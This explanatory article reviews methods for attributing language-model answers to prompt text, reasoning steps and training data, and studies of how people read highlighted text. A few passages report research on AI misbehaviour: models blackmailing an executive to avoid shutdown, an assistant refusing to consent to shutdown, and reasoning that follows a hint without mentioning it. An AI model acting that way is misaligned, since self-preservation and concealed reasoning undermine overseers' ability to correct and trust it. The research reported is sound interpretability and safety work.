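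Together they give document C a score of about 0.46. The same calculation gives document A 0.32 and the question 0.22, and the three scores add up to 1.

This is how CAGE, the method of Walker and Ewetz, works. It can start from any method that scores the influence of each piece of text on each later piece. CAGE treats these scores as a graph, in which every piece of text is a point and every score is a link. It has the same two conditions as Walker and Ewetz's attribution matrix: links run only from earlier to later text, and the scores into each generated piece are non-negative and add up to 1. If A is the table of scores, the traced scores are

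Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

A contains the direct links, A² the routes with one stop, A³ the routes with two, and so on. The sum ends because no route can return to later text.

A document's traced score can also be read as the probability that a random walk starting at the answer ends in that document. At each step, the walk moves to an earlier piece of text with a probability equal to that piece's score, and it stops when it reaches the prompt.

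Walker and Ewetz show that without the second condition, the total score can multiply at each step. If the scores into each step add up to 1.5 instead of 1, the total can grow by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, over ten steps. Negative scores flip the sign of every score traced back through them and can cancel real influence. In an example that allowed both problems, the values became extremely large and the relevant prompt sentences were no longer highlighted.

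The conditions also hide some influences on the answer. Suppose the reasoning includes a doubt, such as "document C may mean the old town hall", which makes "1931" less likely. CAGE sets the doubt's negative score to zero, so whatever prompted the doubt gets no credit for it. And because the prompt's scores must add up to 1, no credit can go to what the model remembers from training. If document C were missing and the model remembered the town hall's date, CAGE would still divide all the credit between the question and document A.

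### Does tracing find the right sentences?

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five scoring methods on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they inserted "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of simple maths problems. A map of the answer should colour only the original sentences. An original sentence counted as covered if it received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. With four original sentences, for example, each had to receive between 12.5% and 37.5%.

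CAGE improved coverage in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and scoring method, by 40% on average. When scores came from deleting one sentence at a time, coverage rose from 19–26% to 42–44%. The highest coverage in the test was 64%, so even that map missed more than a third of the relevant sentences or gave them too much or too little credit. The researchers also assumed that every sentence of a problem matters about equally, and didn't check this by changing the sentences.

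Deletion tests don't rely on that assumption. Walker and Ewetz ran them on datasets including MorehopQA, which has questions that take several steps to answer, such as how many letters are between the first and last letters of a film director's first name. CAGE did better than the same scores without tracing in all 120 comparisons, with average gains of 11% to 16%.

How much the conditions mattered depended on the scores. In a smaller test on Qwen 3 8B, the average probability left after the deletions (lower is better) was 0.241 for sentence deletion without tracing and 0.186 with CAGE. Dropping the requirement that scores add up to 1 raised the latter to 0.212. The requirement made practically no difference when the scores came from attention combined with Integrated Gradients, where the result was 0.351 with it and 0.346 without it.

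### Tracing thousands of tokens at once

CAGE needs scores for every generated piece of text, which takes a lot of computation when the reasoning has thousands of tokens. The tests above used whole sentences to reduce that computation. FlashTrace, the method of Pan and colleagues, works with single tokens but explains many of them together.

It adapts a method called Information Flow Routes, or IFR, which measures how much of a token's internal state came from each earlier token. If y is the state, z is the part that came from an earlier token, and |·| adds up the absolute values of a list of numbers, then

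score = |y| − |y − z|, or 0 if this is negative.

Suppose y = (3, 1) and z = (2, 0). Then |y| is 4 and |y − z| is 2, so the score is 4 − 2 = 2. If z = (−2, 0), the formula gives 4 − 6 = −2, and the score is 0.

IFR repeats this a thousand times to explain a thousand tokens, then averages the results. FlashTrace first adds up the states of all the tokens to explain, then calculates one score for the sum. This saves time because an attention head passes on the same list of numbers from a document word to each reasoning token, multiplied by an attention weight that varies by token. If three reasoning tokens attend to the word with weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, the software can multiply the list once by their sum, 0.6.

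The sum can also lose information. If one token's state is (3, 1) and another's is (−3, 1), the sum is (0, 2), which no longer reflects whatever influenced the first number. Pan and colleagues mention this risk but did not see it harm their results.

FlashTrace then traces the answer back in hops. The first pass explains the answer. The second explains the reasoning tokens, each weighted by the score it got in the first pass. If w₀ and w₁ are the input scores from the two passes and ρ₀ is the share of the first pass that fell on the reasoning, the final input scores are

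w₀ + ρ₀ × w₁.

More hops add more terms, but Pan and colleagues use only one hop after the first pass. In the town hall example, one hop would cover every route with at most one stop. Document C would get 0.45 instead of 0.46, but document A would get 0.23 instead of 0.32, because the route from A through both steps would be left out. The 0.14 of the credit that step 2 passes to step 1 would not reach the input.

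FlashTrace is much faster than IFR for long outputs. With 5,000 generated tokens to explain, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds and IFR took more than 38 minutes. On a set of Wikipedia questions with 2,048 tokens of context, FlashTrace took 3.6 seconds and IFR took 5.1, probably because the answers were short.

To compare accuracy, Pan and colleagues mostly used 100 correctly answered questions per task. The table shows recovery rates in per cent for prompts of about 1,000 tokens. "Random ranking" shows the rate expected by chance.

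| Method | Find 2 numbers | Find 8 numbers | Follow 4 variables | Follow 10 variables | Wikipedia questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sentence deletion | 39.1 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 32.9 |
| AttnLRP | 21.5 | 7.6 | 22.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| IFR | 47.1 | 1.2 | 25.3 | 15.5 | 26.8 |
| FlashTrace | 48.3 | 7.5 | 75.5 | 51.4 | 38.4 |

FlashTrace did much better than the other methods on chains of variables, where the answer depends on a series of linked statements. When there were eight numbers to find, every method did worse than chance.

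It is less clear that the hops account for the improvement. On MorehopQA, Pan and colleagues varied the number of hops and reported two scores from deletion tests, where lower is better. The first is the average probability left after the deletions, and the second adds a penalty if the sizes of the attribution scores don't match the deletions' effects.

| Hops after the first pass | Probability left | With penalty |
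|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.209 |

Going from zero hops to one made the first score slightly worse and improved the second by only 2%, although the paper describes the change as a significant improvement. IFR scored 0.146 and 0.228 on the same data, so nearly all of FlashTrace's advantage there was present without any hops. That advantage must come mainly from adding up the tokens' states before scoring them. The hops may well matter more for the chains of variables, but the published comparison of hop counts covers only MorehopQA.

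These deletion tests also measure the probability of the reasoning and the answer together, so an input word that affects only the phrasing of the reasoning counts as important. This puts the competing methods at a disadvantage because they explained only the answer.

### How errors build up along a route

Multiplying scores also multiplies their errors. If every score on a route is 20% too high, the product is 44% too high after two links and about two and a half times its correct value after five. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel. CAGE's scaling prevents the total from growing, so too much credit for one document means too little for another.

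Maps can also lose credit to irrelevant text at each link in the chain. If each link loses 10%, 59% of the credit is still on relevant routes after five links and 35% after ten. Actual losses may be much larger. In Zhang and colleagues' password test, even the better existing methods put most of the credit on irrelevant text. Pan and colleagues suggest that this kind of noise is why more hops brought no further gains.

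Scaling can also make noise look like a strong link. Raw scores of 0.01 for document A and 0.03 for document C become 0.25 and 0.75, although neither document had much effect on the step.

Repeated statements cause errors even if every score is accurate. If the reasoning states the date twice, leave-one-out may give both statements a score of zero, because removing one leaves the other in place. Any route from the document to the answer through either statement then also scores zero, however strongly the document influenced both.

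Scoring whole sentences can also credit a document that the answer didn't need. Suppose step 2 reads, "The town hall, a brick building, opened in 1931." The word "brick" comes from document D and the date from document C, so each document gets half of the credit for the sentence. The answer needs only the date, but multiplying the scores gives document D as much credit as document C. A token-level map can avoid this, since most of the credit for the answer would go to "1931" and little to "brick".

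### Measuring every link by deletion

AttriCoT, a method from IBM Research, measures the links between steps without multiplying them. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, describe the text with a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that state how each variable depends on the others. There is one equation for each generated sentence or other unit:

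average log-probability of unit t ≈ constant + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + β₁y₁ + β₂y₂ + …

Here x stands for the input units and y for the earlier output units. As in ContextCite's linear model, each variable is 1 if its unit is present and 0 if it is deleted, and the coefficients α and β are the attribution scores.

The software estimates them with leave-one-out, recording the new log-probability of everything that follows the deleted unit. One run therefore measures a unit's effect on all later units. A question with 5 sentences and an output with 40 needs 45 runs, plus one for the original text. In this default version, each score is a leave-one-out score unless the software adds an optional penalty on large coefficients. The equations add information beyond leave-one-out only when the software also deletes units in pairs.

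Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT with four reasoning models of 8 to 14 billion parameters and five sets of maths, science, general knowledge and logic questions. For each unit, they deleted up to 20% of the earlier units, starting with those a method ranked highest, and measured the fall in the unit's log-probability. AttriCoT did better than methods that use a similar number of runs in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. On GSM8K's school maths problems, it beat the closest competitor by 3% to 19%. Asking a language model to rank the steps did much worse. Using twice as many runs, with pairs of deletions, improved the GSM8K results by less than 1%.

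The test favours AttriCoT, because AttriCoT's scores are themselves drops in log-probability after a deletion. The closest competitor, from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), blocks the model's attention to one sentence and measures the KL divergence at later tokens, so its scores include changes in the probabilities of words the model didn't write.

AttriCoT's maps suggest that models return to the question partway through their reasoning. At the start of the output, input sentences had a high average score relative to the average for all earlier text. This ratio fell until roughly 20% to 40% of the way through the output, then rose to a second peak between 50% and 80%. The second peak came later on harder problems. Because the ratio compares averages, longer reasoning doesn't by itself lower it. Wei and colleagues think the models were checking an answer against the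 question, but they haven't yet tested this by examining what the sentences at the peak do.

For the town hall example, AttriCoT would show a strong link from document C to step 2, and another from step 2 to the answer. The direct link from document C to the answer could be close to zero, because step 2 stays in place when the software deletes the document. Multiplying the first two scores wouldn't give the document's total effect. If deleting document C lowers the log-probability of step 2 by 3, and deleting step 2 lowers the answer's by 2, the product of 6 doesn't correspond to any change in the answer. To work out the total effect, we would need to know how often the model would still write step 2 without document C.

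### Deeper paths in correct answers

Some researchers draw attribution graphs of the network's internal calculations instead of the written steps. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) used such graphs in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* to compare correct and incorrect answers to questions that require several Wikipedia passages. For each of three datasets, they drew graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from Llama-3 8B. Another language model judged which answers were correct.

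Each point in these graphs stands for one token's state at one layer of the network. The software calculates the links by replacing parts of the network with transcoders, which break the activity of those parts into simpler features, and by holding the attention weights fixed. This turns the calculation into a sum whose terms the software can trace back to individual tokens.

The graphs of correct answers had longer paths and more links. In those of incorrect answers, more of the flow passed through a single point, and more neighbouring points had no links between them. Correct answers also involved more activity in the middle layers, roughly 8 to 18, while incorrect answers relied more on the early layers. The results for Qwen-3 8B were similar.

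The path runs through the network's layers, so a deeper path doesn't mean that the model wrote more reasoning steps. The difference also doesn't prove that shallow processing caused the errors, because the correct and incorrect groups contain different questions, and harder questions may produce different graphs for other reasons, such as longer passages. The graph also can't show why the model attended to one passage and not another, because the attention weights are held fixed.

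Guo and colleagues have stronger evidence from an intervention. For questions with both useful and distracting passages, they found that the question had less influence on incorrect answers than on correct ones, while the retrieved text increasingly dominated. Strengthening the question's influence inside the model corrected some of the wrong answers.

### Writing the reasoning again

All the maps of written reasoning described so far keep the text fixed, but Bogdan and colleagues also let the model write new endings. They took 20 reasoning chains by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten difficult maths problems. For each sentence, the model wrote 100 continuations from just after the sentence and 100 from just before it. From the second group, the researchers kept only those whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original. They measured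 the original sentence's importance as the KL divergence between the two groups' distributions of final answers.

In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four bits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations that reached the right answer rose sharply there.

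The method that blocks attention while keeping the text fixed found different links. The strongest connected the decision to recheck the 20-bit answer with the later discovery of a discrepancy, and the decimal value 419,430 with a later check of it. None of them involved sentence 13. Across all 20 chains, the fixed-text and rewritten-text scores for pairs of sentences had an average correlation of only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

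Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial because the rewritten-text scores contain random noise and the methods measure partly different things. That is a reasonable defence of both methods, but it also means neither map can replace the other.

Suppose the model in the town hall example first writes a plan, "I should find out when the town hall opened." If we delete the plan but keep everything else, step 2 still gives the date, and the probability of "1931" hardly changes. If the model writes the rest again, it may never look up the town hall. Say it states the town hall's date in 95% of new chains with the plan and in 40% without it. Chains that state the date answer "1931" 98% of the time, and the others do so 5% of the time. The probability of the right answer is then

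0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.93 with the plan, and

0.40 × 0.98 + 0.60 × 0.05 ≈ 0.42 without it.

The difference of 0.51 also equals the change in how often the model states the date (0.55) multiplied by the effect of stating it on the answer (0.93). Multiplying along the route works here because both factors are differences in probability and the plan affects the answer only through that one step. The shares on a CAGE map aren't differences in probability, so their product doesn't predict how the answer would change.

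It is also common for a map to show a strong link from a sentence that has little effect on the answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B decide whether to invite job applicants to an interview. When the reasoning included the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", the decision was no 99% of the time. But the sentence had a minuscule effect, because the earlier reasoning had already settled the decision. If the sentence were missing, the model would presumably write something similar. A map that keeps the text fixed could still show a strong link from this sentence to the answer.

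Models often restore content that researchers remove from a chain of reasoning, so Macar and colleagues also kept resampling until a sentence's content no longer appeared anywhere in the rest of the chain. They found clear differences between types of sentences only after taking this step.

Deleting part of a text while keeping the rest fixed can also leave wording that the model would never have written, such as "In that same year" after a deleted date. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into chains of reasoning and let the model continue. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other chains had small and unstable effects on the model's final decision. Sentences that the model had produced at that point changed the decision much more, in some cases completely.

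The main drawback of rewriting is the amount of computation it takes. The chains that Bogdan and colleagues studied had an average of 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations per sentence would take more than 14,000 continuations for one chain. A method like AttriCoT would need about 150 runs, none of which would generate new text. Rewriting is more practical for a few source documents. To find the total effect of document C, we could remove it, have the model write 100 new chains, and compare how often it answers "1931" with and without the document. With 100 chains, the standard error of each percentage can be as high as 5 points, so we would need more chains to detect small effects.

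### Is a link a reason?

A link on a map means that one piece of text made another more likely, according to the method that produced the map. It doesn't show why. In one of the tests by Walker and Ewetz, a model had to list three of the facts in its prompt, and the map was meant to explain the second and third. CAGE also coloured the prompt sentence behind the first fact. The researchers take this to mean that the model was keeping track of what it had listed to avoid repeating it. That may be right, but the map would look much the same if the first fact had influenced the later ones by setting a format, or by making the model more likely to copy whole sentences. A direct test would be to change the first fact in the model's list to a different one from the prompt and check whether the model then avoids repeating that one.

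The reasons a model gives in its reasoning text can also mislead. Macar and colleagues gave four models a scenario in which an AI assistant finds out that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some of the chains that ended in blackmail contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Such sentences disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, and removing them hardly changed how the model acted. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect. The researchers don't rule out that self-preservation still plays a role inside the models.

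An influence can also spread over so many steps that no single link stands out. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They selected 40 chains in which a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning, and had the model finish it 100 times. The more of the original reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no jump at any one sentence.

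A misleading source document could have the same kind of effect. Its influence would pass through dozens of weak links, and a map that omits weak links to reduce clutter would not show most of them.

The hint also made the model write "Wait", a word that often starts a correction, 30% less often. An attribution matrix has rows only for tokens in the output, so it has no row for a correction the model never made.

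## Can the same colouring trace an answer to training documents?

An attribution matrix also has no columns for training documents. If a model answers from memory that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937, a map of its input can't show the source of the date. Some tools therefore colour training documents, or colour the answer according to what those documents contain. These displays look much like the maps described so far, but their colours mean something else.

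A source document is part of the input, so the software can delete it and run the model again. A training document changed the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, during training. Deleting text from the prompt doesn't reverse those changes, and other training documents changed the same weights. The direct test is to train a second model without the document and compare the two. For a large model, that costs millions of dollars. Training also varies from run to run, so a small difference between the models may have nothing to do with the document.

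### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s, estimate what this test would find. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They gave each training passage the score

influence ≈ ∇f · (G + λI)⁻¹ · (−∇L).

The first term, ∇f, is the direction of weight change that would make the answer more likely. The last term, −∇L, is the direction that training on the passage moves the weights. The score is high if the two directions agree. The matrix G measures how sharply the model's predictions change when the weights move, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Inverting the matrix reduces the contribution of movements that would change many other predictions.

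Suppose a model has only two weights, ∇f is (2, 1), and training on a passage moves the weights by (0.3, −0.1). Without the correction, the score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the correction divides the first weight's contribution by ten and leaves the second unchanged, the score becomes 0.06 − 0.1 = −0.04. The passage now appears to make the answer slightly less likely.

One test measured which training passages most influenced an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages shared words with the refusal, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little else to do with it. For a model with 52 billion parameters, they included a science-fiction scene in which a computer called Hal faces separation from its crew, and a story about a man close to dying of thirst in the desert.

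These scores are rough. Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the training data and considered only the weights in the feed-forward layers. They also calculated the scores for pretrained models, although the assistant had been trained further. The formula estimates the effect of a small change near the finished weights, and earlier studies had found that such estimates poorly match the results of actual retraining.

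### Three ways to colour the same passage

Grosse and colleagues also coloured the words inside each passage, and tried three ways of doing so:

- **By position:** The score is the part of the weight change that arises at the word's position.
- **As input:** The score estimates the effect of weakening the word as something the model reads.
- **As output:** The score estimates the effect of no longer training the model to predict the word.

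For the prompt "Water is composed of" and the answer "hydrogen and oxygen", the most influential passage was about hydrogen cars and contained the same sentence. The table shows some of the words that stood out in that passage and in the desert story.

| Colouring | Hydrogen cars | Desert story |
|---|---|---|
| By position | "of" | "he", "well" |
| As input | "water" | – |
| As output | "hydrogen" | "monster", "anything to drink" |

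"Of" stands out because the model predicts "hydrogen" when it reaches "of", so the colour falls one word early. This shift can't fully explain the desert story, where the words just before "monster" and "anything to drink" are "this" and "have". The calculation at each position also uses information from earlier words and affects the predictions of later ones, so a word can receive credit that has little to do with its own meaning.

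The position and output colourings divide the same total differently, so neither is simply wrong. Grosse and colleagues mostly used the position version to find influential sentences or paragraphs. They learned little from whether a single word's score was positive or negative.

### Better estimates, and checks on them

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) later extended the search to an entire training set, the 160 billion tokens used to train a model with 8 billion parameters. Keyword search was better at finding passages that state a fact. The paper's gradient method, TrackStar, was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to give the fact after one extra training step. Many of those passages only mentioned common names or similar relationships. So in training data too, a passage can influence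 an answer without supporting it, although influence and support aligned more closely in larger models.

A more recent study changes which words light up. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on made-up facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. They traced many failures to the usual training loss, whose gradient for a word is

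(1 − p) × (gradient of the negative log-odds),

where p is the probability the model gives the word. As in gradient maps of the input, near-certainty shrinks the gradient, so the words that a model has learned best can get almost no colour.

Yu and colleagues used the log-odds gradient instead. In a document from which the model learned a rule for sorting objects, the highest scores moved from the names of the objects to the words for the outcome. The document rose from 1,499th to 12th out of 1,500.

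Averaging over whole documents also diluted the effect of the few words that mattered. In one test, the standard method found 1% of the correct documents. Scoring each document by its top ten words raised this to 30%, using log-odds raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%.

They also removed the highest-ranked documents from a separate dataset and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by 30% when they ranked documents with the original method of Grosse and colleagues, and by 46% when they used a version based on log-odds and the top ten words. These drops are much better evidence of influence than a plausible-looking map, though the tests used further training on small datasets, not the original training of a large model.

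Other checks give less reason to trust these methods. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods based on gradients, internal states, text embeddings or shared words. Methods of different types agreed little on which training documents mattered, so two tools may well highlight different documents for the same answer. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

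Groups of documents are easier to test than single ones. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study that scored the influence of 5.68 million of the roughly 1.26 billion documents in Olmo 3's training data. The researchers then made the model "unlearn" the literary documents that scored highest for influence on its answers about social situations. Its performance on those questions fell further than when it unlearned random literary documents. This supports the influence scores for the group, but doesn't confirm that the colour of any one word is correct.

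Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, work in the opposite direction. They adjust the model to make the answer more likely, and separately to make it less likely, then measure how the model's loss on the training texts changes.

### An interface for fine-tuning data

*LLM Attributor* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that shows such scores to developers. The developer selects a phrase in the answer, and the tool lists the fine-tuning examples with the highest and lowest influence estimates. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset.) It can also compare two possible answers side by side.

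In one example, a model blames the 2023 Hawaii wildfires on "directed-energy weapons", a conspiracy theory, and sometimes on "dry weather". The training document ranked highest for the conspiracy theory is a social media post that promotes it. The developer deletes the post, adds reliable articles and fine-tunes the model again, and it then answers correctly. Because the developer made both changes at once, the result doesn't show that the post alone caused the error.

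The tool also displays keywords from the listed examples. It picks words that are distinctive of those texts, so a keyword may have had no particular influence on the answer.

### Wording that also appears in the training data

*OLMoTrace* describes Ai2 software that starts by finding the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. It doesn't estimate influence. The software can search 4.6 trillion tokens in a few seconds because it has sorted every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows.

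The software then keeps only the stretches made up of the rarest words, at most one for every 20 tokens of the answer (23 for an answer of 450 tokens). It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and uses keyword search to score how relevant each document is to the prompt and the whole answer. The higher the best document's score, the stronger the stretch's colour. A strong colour therefore indicates a document on a similar topic and doesn't measure how much that document influenced the answer.

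A match doesn't show that a document influenced the answer, because the model could have learned the same words from many others or put them together itself. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) asked the model for his own conference biography, and it wrongly stated that he worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace matched phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to documents about other people or topics. Ai2's announcement, which Willison quotes, says the tool lets users see "why" the model does something, but the OLMoTrace paper warns against treating the matched documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

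*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether exact matches matter by retraining a model without them. Liu and colleagues collected 50-token passages that a model could finish when given the first half, removed every exact copy from the training data, and trained a new model. The new model could still finish about 40% of the passages, so the exact copies weren't necessary in those cases. It could no longer finish the rest, which suggests that a long exact match can be a real clue to where an output came from.

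When the researchers also removed partial matches, only about 1% of the passages survived. Most of the 40% had therefore depended on near copies or shorter fragments, which a search for the complete passage would miss.

An answer may draw on the training data even when no match is found. Changing a few words can hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming variables in code broke long matches into short ones that many documents shared, and OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first. A model can also learn a fact from a document and state it in different words. Because OLMoTrace discards most of the matches it finds, even an uncoloured phrase may appear word for word in the training data.

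The amount of matching text is also easy to misread. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's answers to moral questions and found 86% of the matched tokens in the reasoning, 12% in the explanations and about 1% in the decisions. A decision that is only a word or two long can contain little matching text, however strongly the training data shaped it.

### Counting words that occur together

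STIM (Source-aware Token-level Identification of Memorization) uses word counts to judge whether a model is following familiar patterns. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the written reasoning of a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model.

For each token, STIM counts how often each of the model's 20 most likely candidates follows the preceding words in a training corpus. The "local" score is the Spearman correlation between these counts and the candidates' probabilities, so it is high if common continuations get higher probabilities. A "long-range" score uses how often the candidates occur together with five influential words in the prompt, and a "mid-range" score does the same for the answer so far. Another attribution method picks those five words, so its mistakes carry over into STIM.

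In one problem, the model miscounted how often a fruit appeared in a list and wrote that it was "appearing 5 times". The "5" had a local score of 0.81, a mid-range score of 0.24 and a long-range score of 0.03. Li and colleagues conclude that the model followed a common phrase instead of counting.

They then looked at wrong tokens in school maths, formula, counting and capitalization problems. The local score was the highest for 67% of wrong tokens in ordinary maths problems, and for 44% to 66% in the other tasks and in unusual versions of each task. The paper describes local memorization as "leading to up to 67% of wrong tokens". That is too strong, because one score has to be the highest even if all are low, and the researchers didn't change the training data to see whether the errors went away.

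A high score isn't in itself a sign of error, either. Correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones in the ordinary problems, but lower scores in the unusual versions. STIM is more useful for deciding where to look within a step already known to be wrong. The highest-scoring token in such a step was an error 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a random token.

The counts may also come from the wrong data. Li and colleagues used the Dolma 1.7 corpus, but the OLMoTrace paper lists a different dataset, olmo-mix-1124, for the OLMo 2 model it describes.

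### What to ask about highlighted training text

A reader who sees such highlighting should first ask whether it shows an influence estimate, a text match or a co-occurrence score, because each calls for different follow-up questions.

| Highlighting | What it suggests | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Influence estimate | Training on the passage may have made the answer more likely | Do the colours mark words as input, as output or by position? Did anyone remove the passage and retrain the model? |
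| Text match | The same wording exists in the training data | How common is the phrase? Does the document make the same claim? |
| Co-occurrence score | The model prefers words that often appear together | Did the counts come from this model's training data? Do correct words score just as high? |

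## How do people read the colours?

The software turns each score into a colour, and a reader interprets the colour. At either step, readers can get a false impression from accurate scores. Some colour scales make tiny effects look large, and readers tend to see longer words as more important.

### From score to colour

Suppose a tool explains the word "made" in the bridge answer with leave-one-out scores for individual document words. The table gives invented scores for five of them. The two rows below the scores show how dark each word would be on two scales, as a percentage of the darkest shade. The highest score on the whole map is 2.00, for the influence of "1931" in document A on "1931" in the answer.

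| | bridge | opened | made | of | steel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Darkness, relative to the row's highest score | 20 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| Darkness, relative to the map's highest score | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 |

The word "made" in document B looks decisive when its row is coloured on its own scale, but the whole row is almost blank when all rows share one scale. Deleting that word would lower the probability of "made" in the answer from, say, 0.80 to 0.72. Scaling by row helps a reader find the most influential word for one answer token, but it hides how weak that influence may be unless a legend gives the actual scores.

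Researchers also stretch scores to fill the colour range. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* ("saliency" is another word for this kind of importance score), Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) divided every SHAP score by 0.405, the highest in their data. The darkest shade therefore stood for 0.405, not 1, but readers could still compare sentences because every score was divided by the same number.

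"Opened" has a score of −0.08, which means that deleting it would make "made" more likely. Both scales in the table leave "opened" blank because the tool drops negative scores. A tool that ignored the minus sign would shade it at 80% on the row's scale, as if it were strong evidence for "made". Showing negative scores in a second colour avoids both problems.

Some tools clip the scores, giving every score at or above a ceiling the darkest shade. This is useful when one extreme value, such as the attention on a sink token, would otherwise leave the rest of the map pale. But with a ceiling of 0.10, the score of 0.10 for "made" would look the same as the score of 2.00 for "1931".

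The software also has to combine the scores of tokens that form a single word. If "Strauss" is split into three tokens with scores of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10, the word's score is 0.45 if the tool adds them, 0.30 if it takes the highest and 0.15 if it averages them. A one-token word with a score of 0.20 would be darker than "Strauss" only if the tool averages.

Sentences raise the same problem, since adding up scores favours long sentences and averaging can hide a single decisive word. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a method that can score whole sentences first, then split a few of them into smaller units and score those. The resulting map can give a long sentence and a short phrase the same shade.

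Another option is to let readers choose which words to check. Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAQuer* that highlighting the sources of a whole sentence can overwhelm someone who wants to check one fact in it. In their system, the reader selects a few words, such as "They deserve to know what they are eating". The software rewrites them as a complete statement, with "Consumers" in place of "They", and highlights only the source text that supports it. This shortened the highlighted text considerably, but the tests used simulated selections, so they don't show whether people check facts faster or better. The highlights also don't show whether the supporting text influenced the model's output.

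### Do people see what the colours are meant to show?

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from English reviews, with each word in a shade of red. The participants rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to a model that judges whether a review is positive. The researchers had chosen the shades at random, so long words were no darker on average than short ones, and any effect of word length on the ratings had to come from the readers.

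The shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings. Longer words also got higher ratings, up to about eight letters, after which the ratings fell. One likely reason for the rise is that a longer word has a larger coloured area. Participants also rated emotionally charged words higher and words in longer sentences lower, and their ratings rose as the session went on.

Some participants let their own opinions affect their ratings. One gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter to the model. This is a particular problem for attribution maps, since models often use punctuation.

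Word length also affected the ratings in a German study with 25 people and in a third study, which had 60 people and used real Integrated Gradients scores. A word's position in its sentence had a clear effect only in the German study, so it is less of a concern.

In two of the three studies, ratings also depended on how a word's shade ranked among the others in its sentence. Readers may therefore interpret the same shade somewhat differently from one sentence to the next, even if a tool uses the same scale for every answer.

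Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies in the third study. Replacing the colours with a small bar for each word removed the effect of word length but not the effect of rank. Adjusting the colours to cancel out the distortions found in the first study stopped the ratings from drifting during the session, but it replaced the word-length effect with a different one that was just as distorting.

Jacovi and colleagues then tested whether the colour of one word changes how important its neighbour seems. They recruited 100 people and used 150 sentences from Wikipedia. With random colours, a dark word on the left made a moderately coloured word seem more important if the two formed a phrase, as "New" and "York" do. Dark neighbours outside the phrase made the word seem less important. With real SHAP scores, the effects within phrases came from the word on the right instead, so the direction is hard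 to predict. Word length distorted the ratings here too.

In these studies, participants saw short sentences and judged only how important a word looked. People who use a question-answering system have to decide whether to believe the answer.

### Highlights on wrong answers

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) studied that decision in *HoT*, short for "highlighted chain of thought". The model repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then writes its reasoning with tags around the phrases that refer to those facts. Software turns the tags into colours.

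The model therefore writes the highlights itself, and no one measures whether the highlighted facts influenced the answer. The highlights point to facts in the question (which may include a passage to read), not to retrieved documents.

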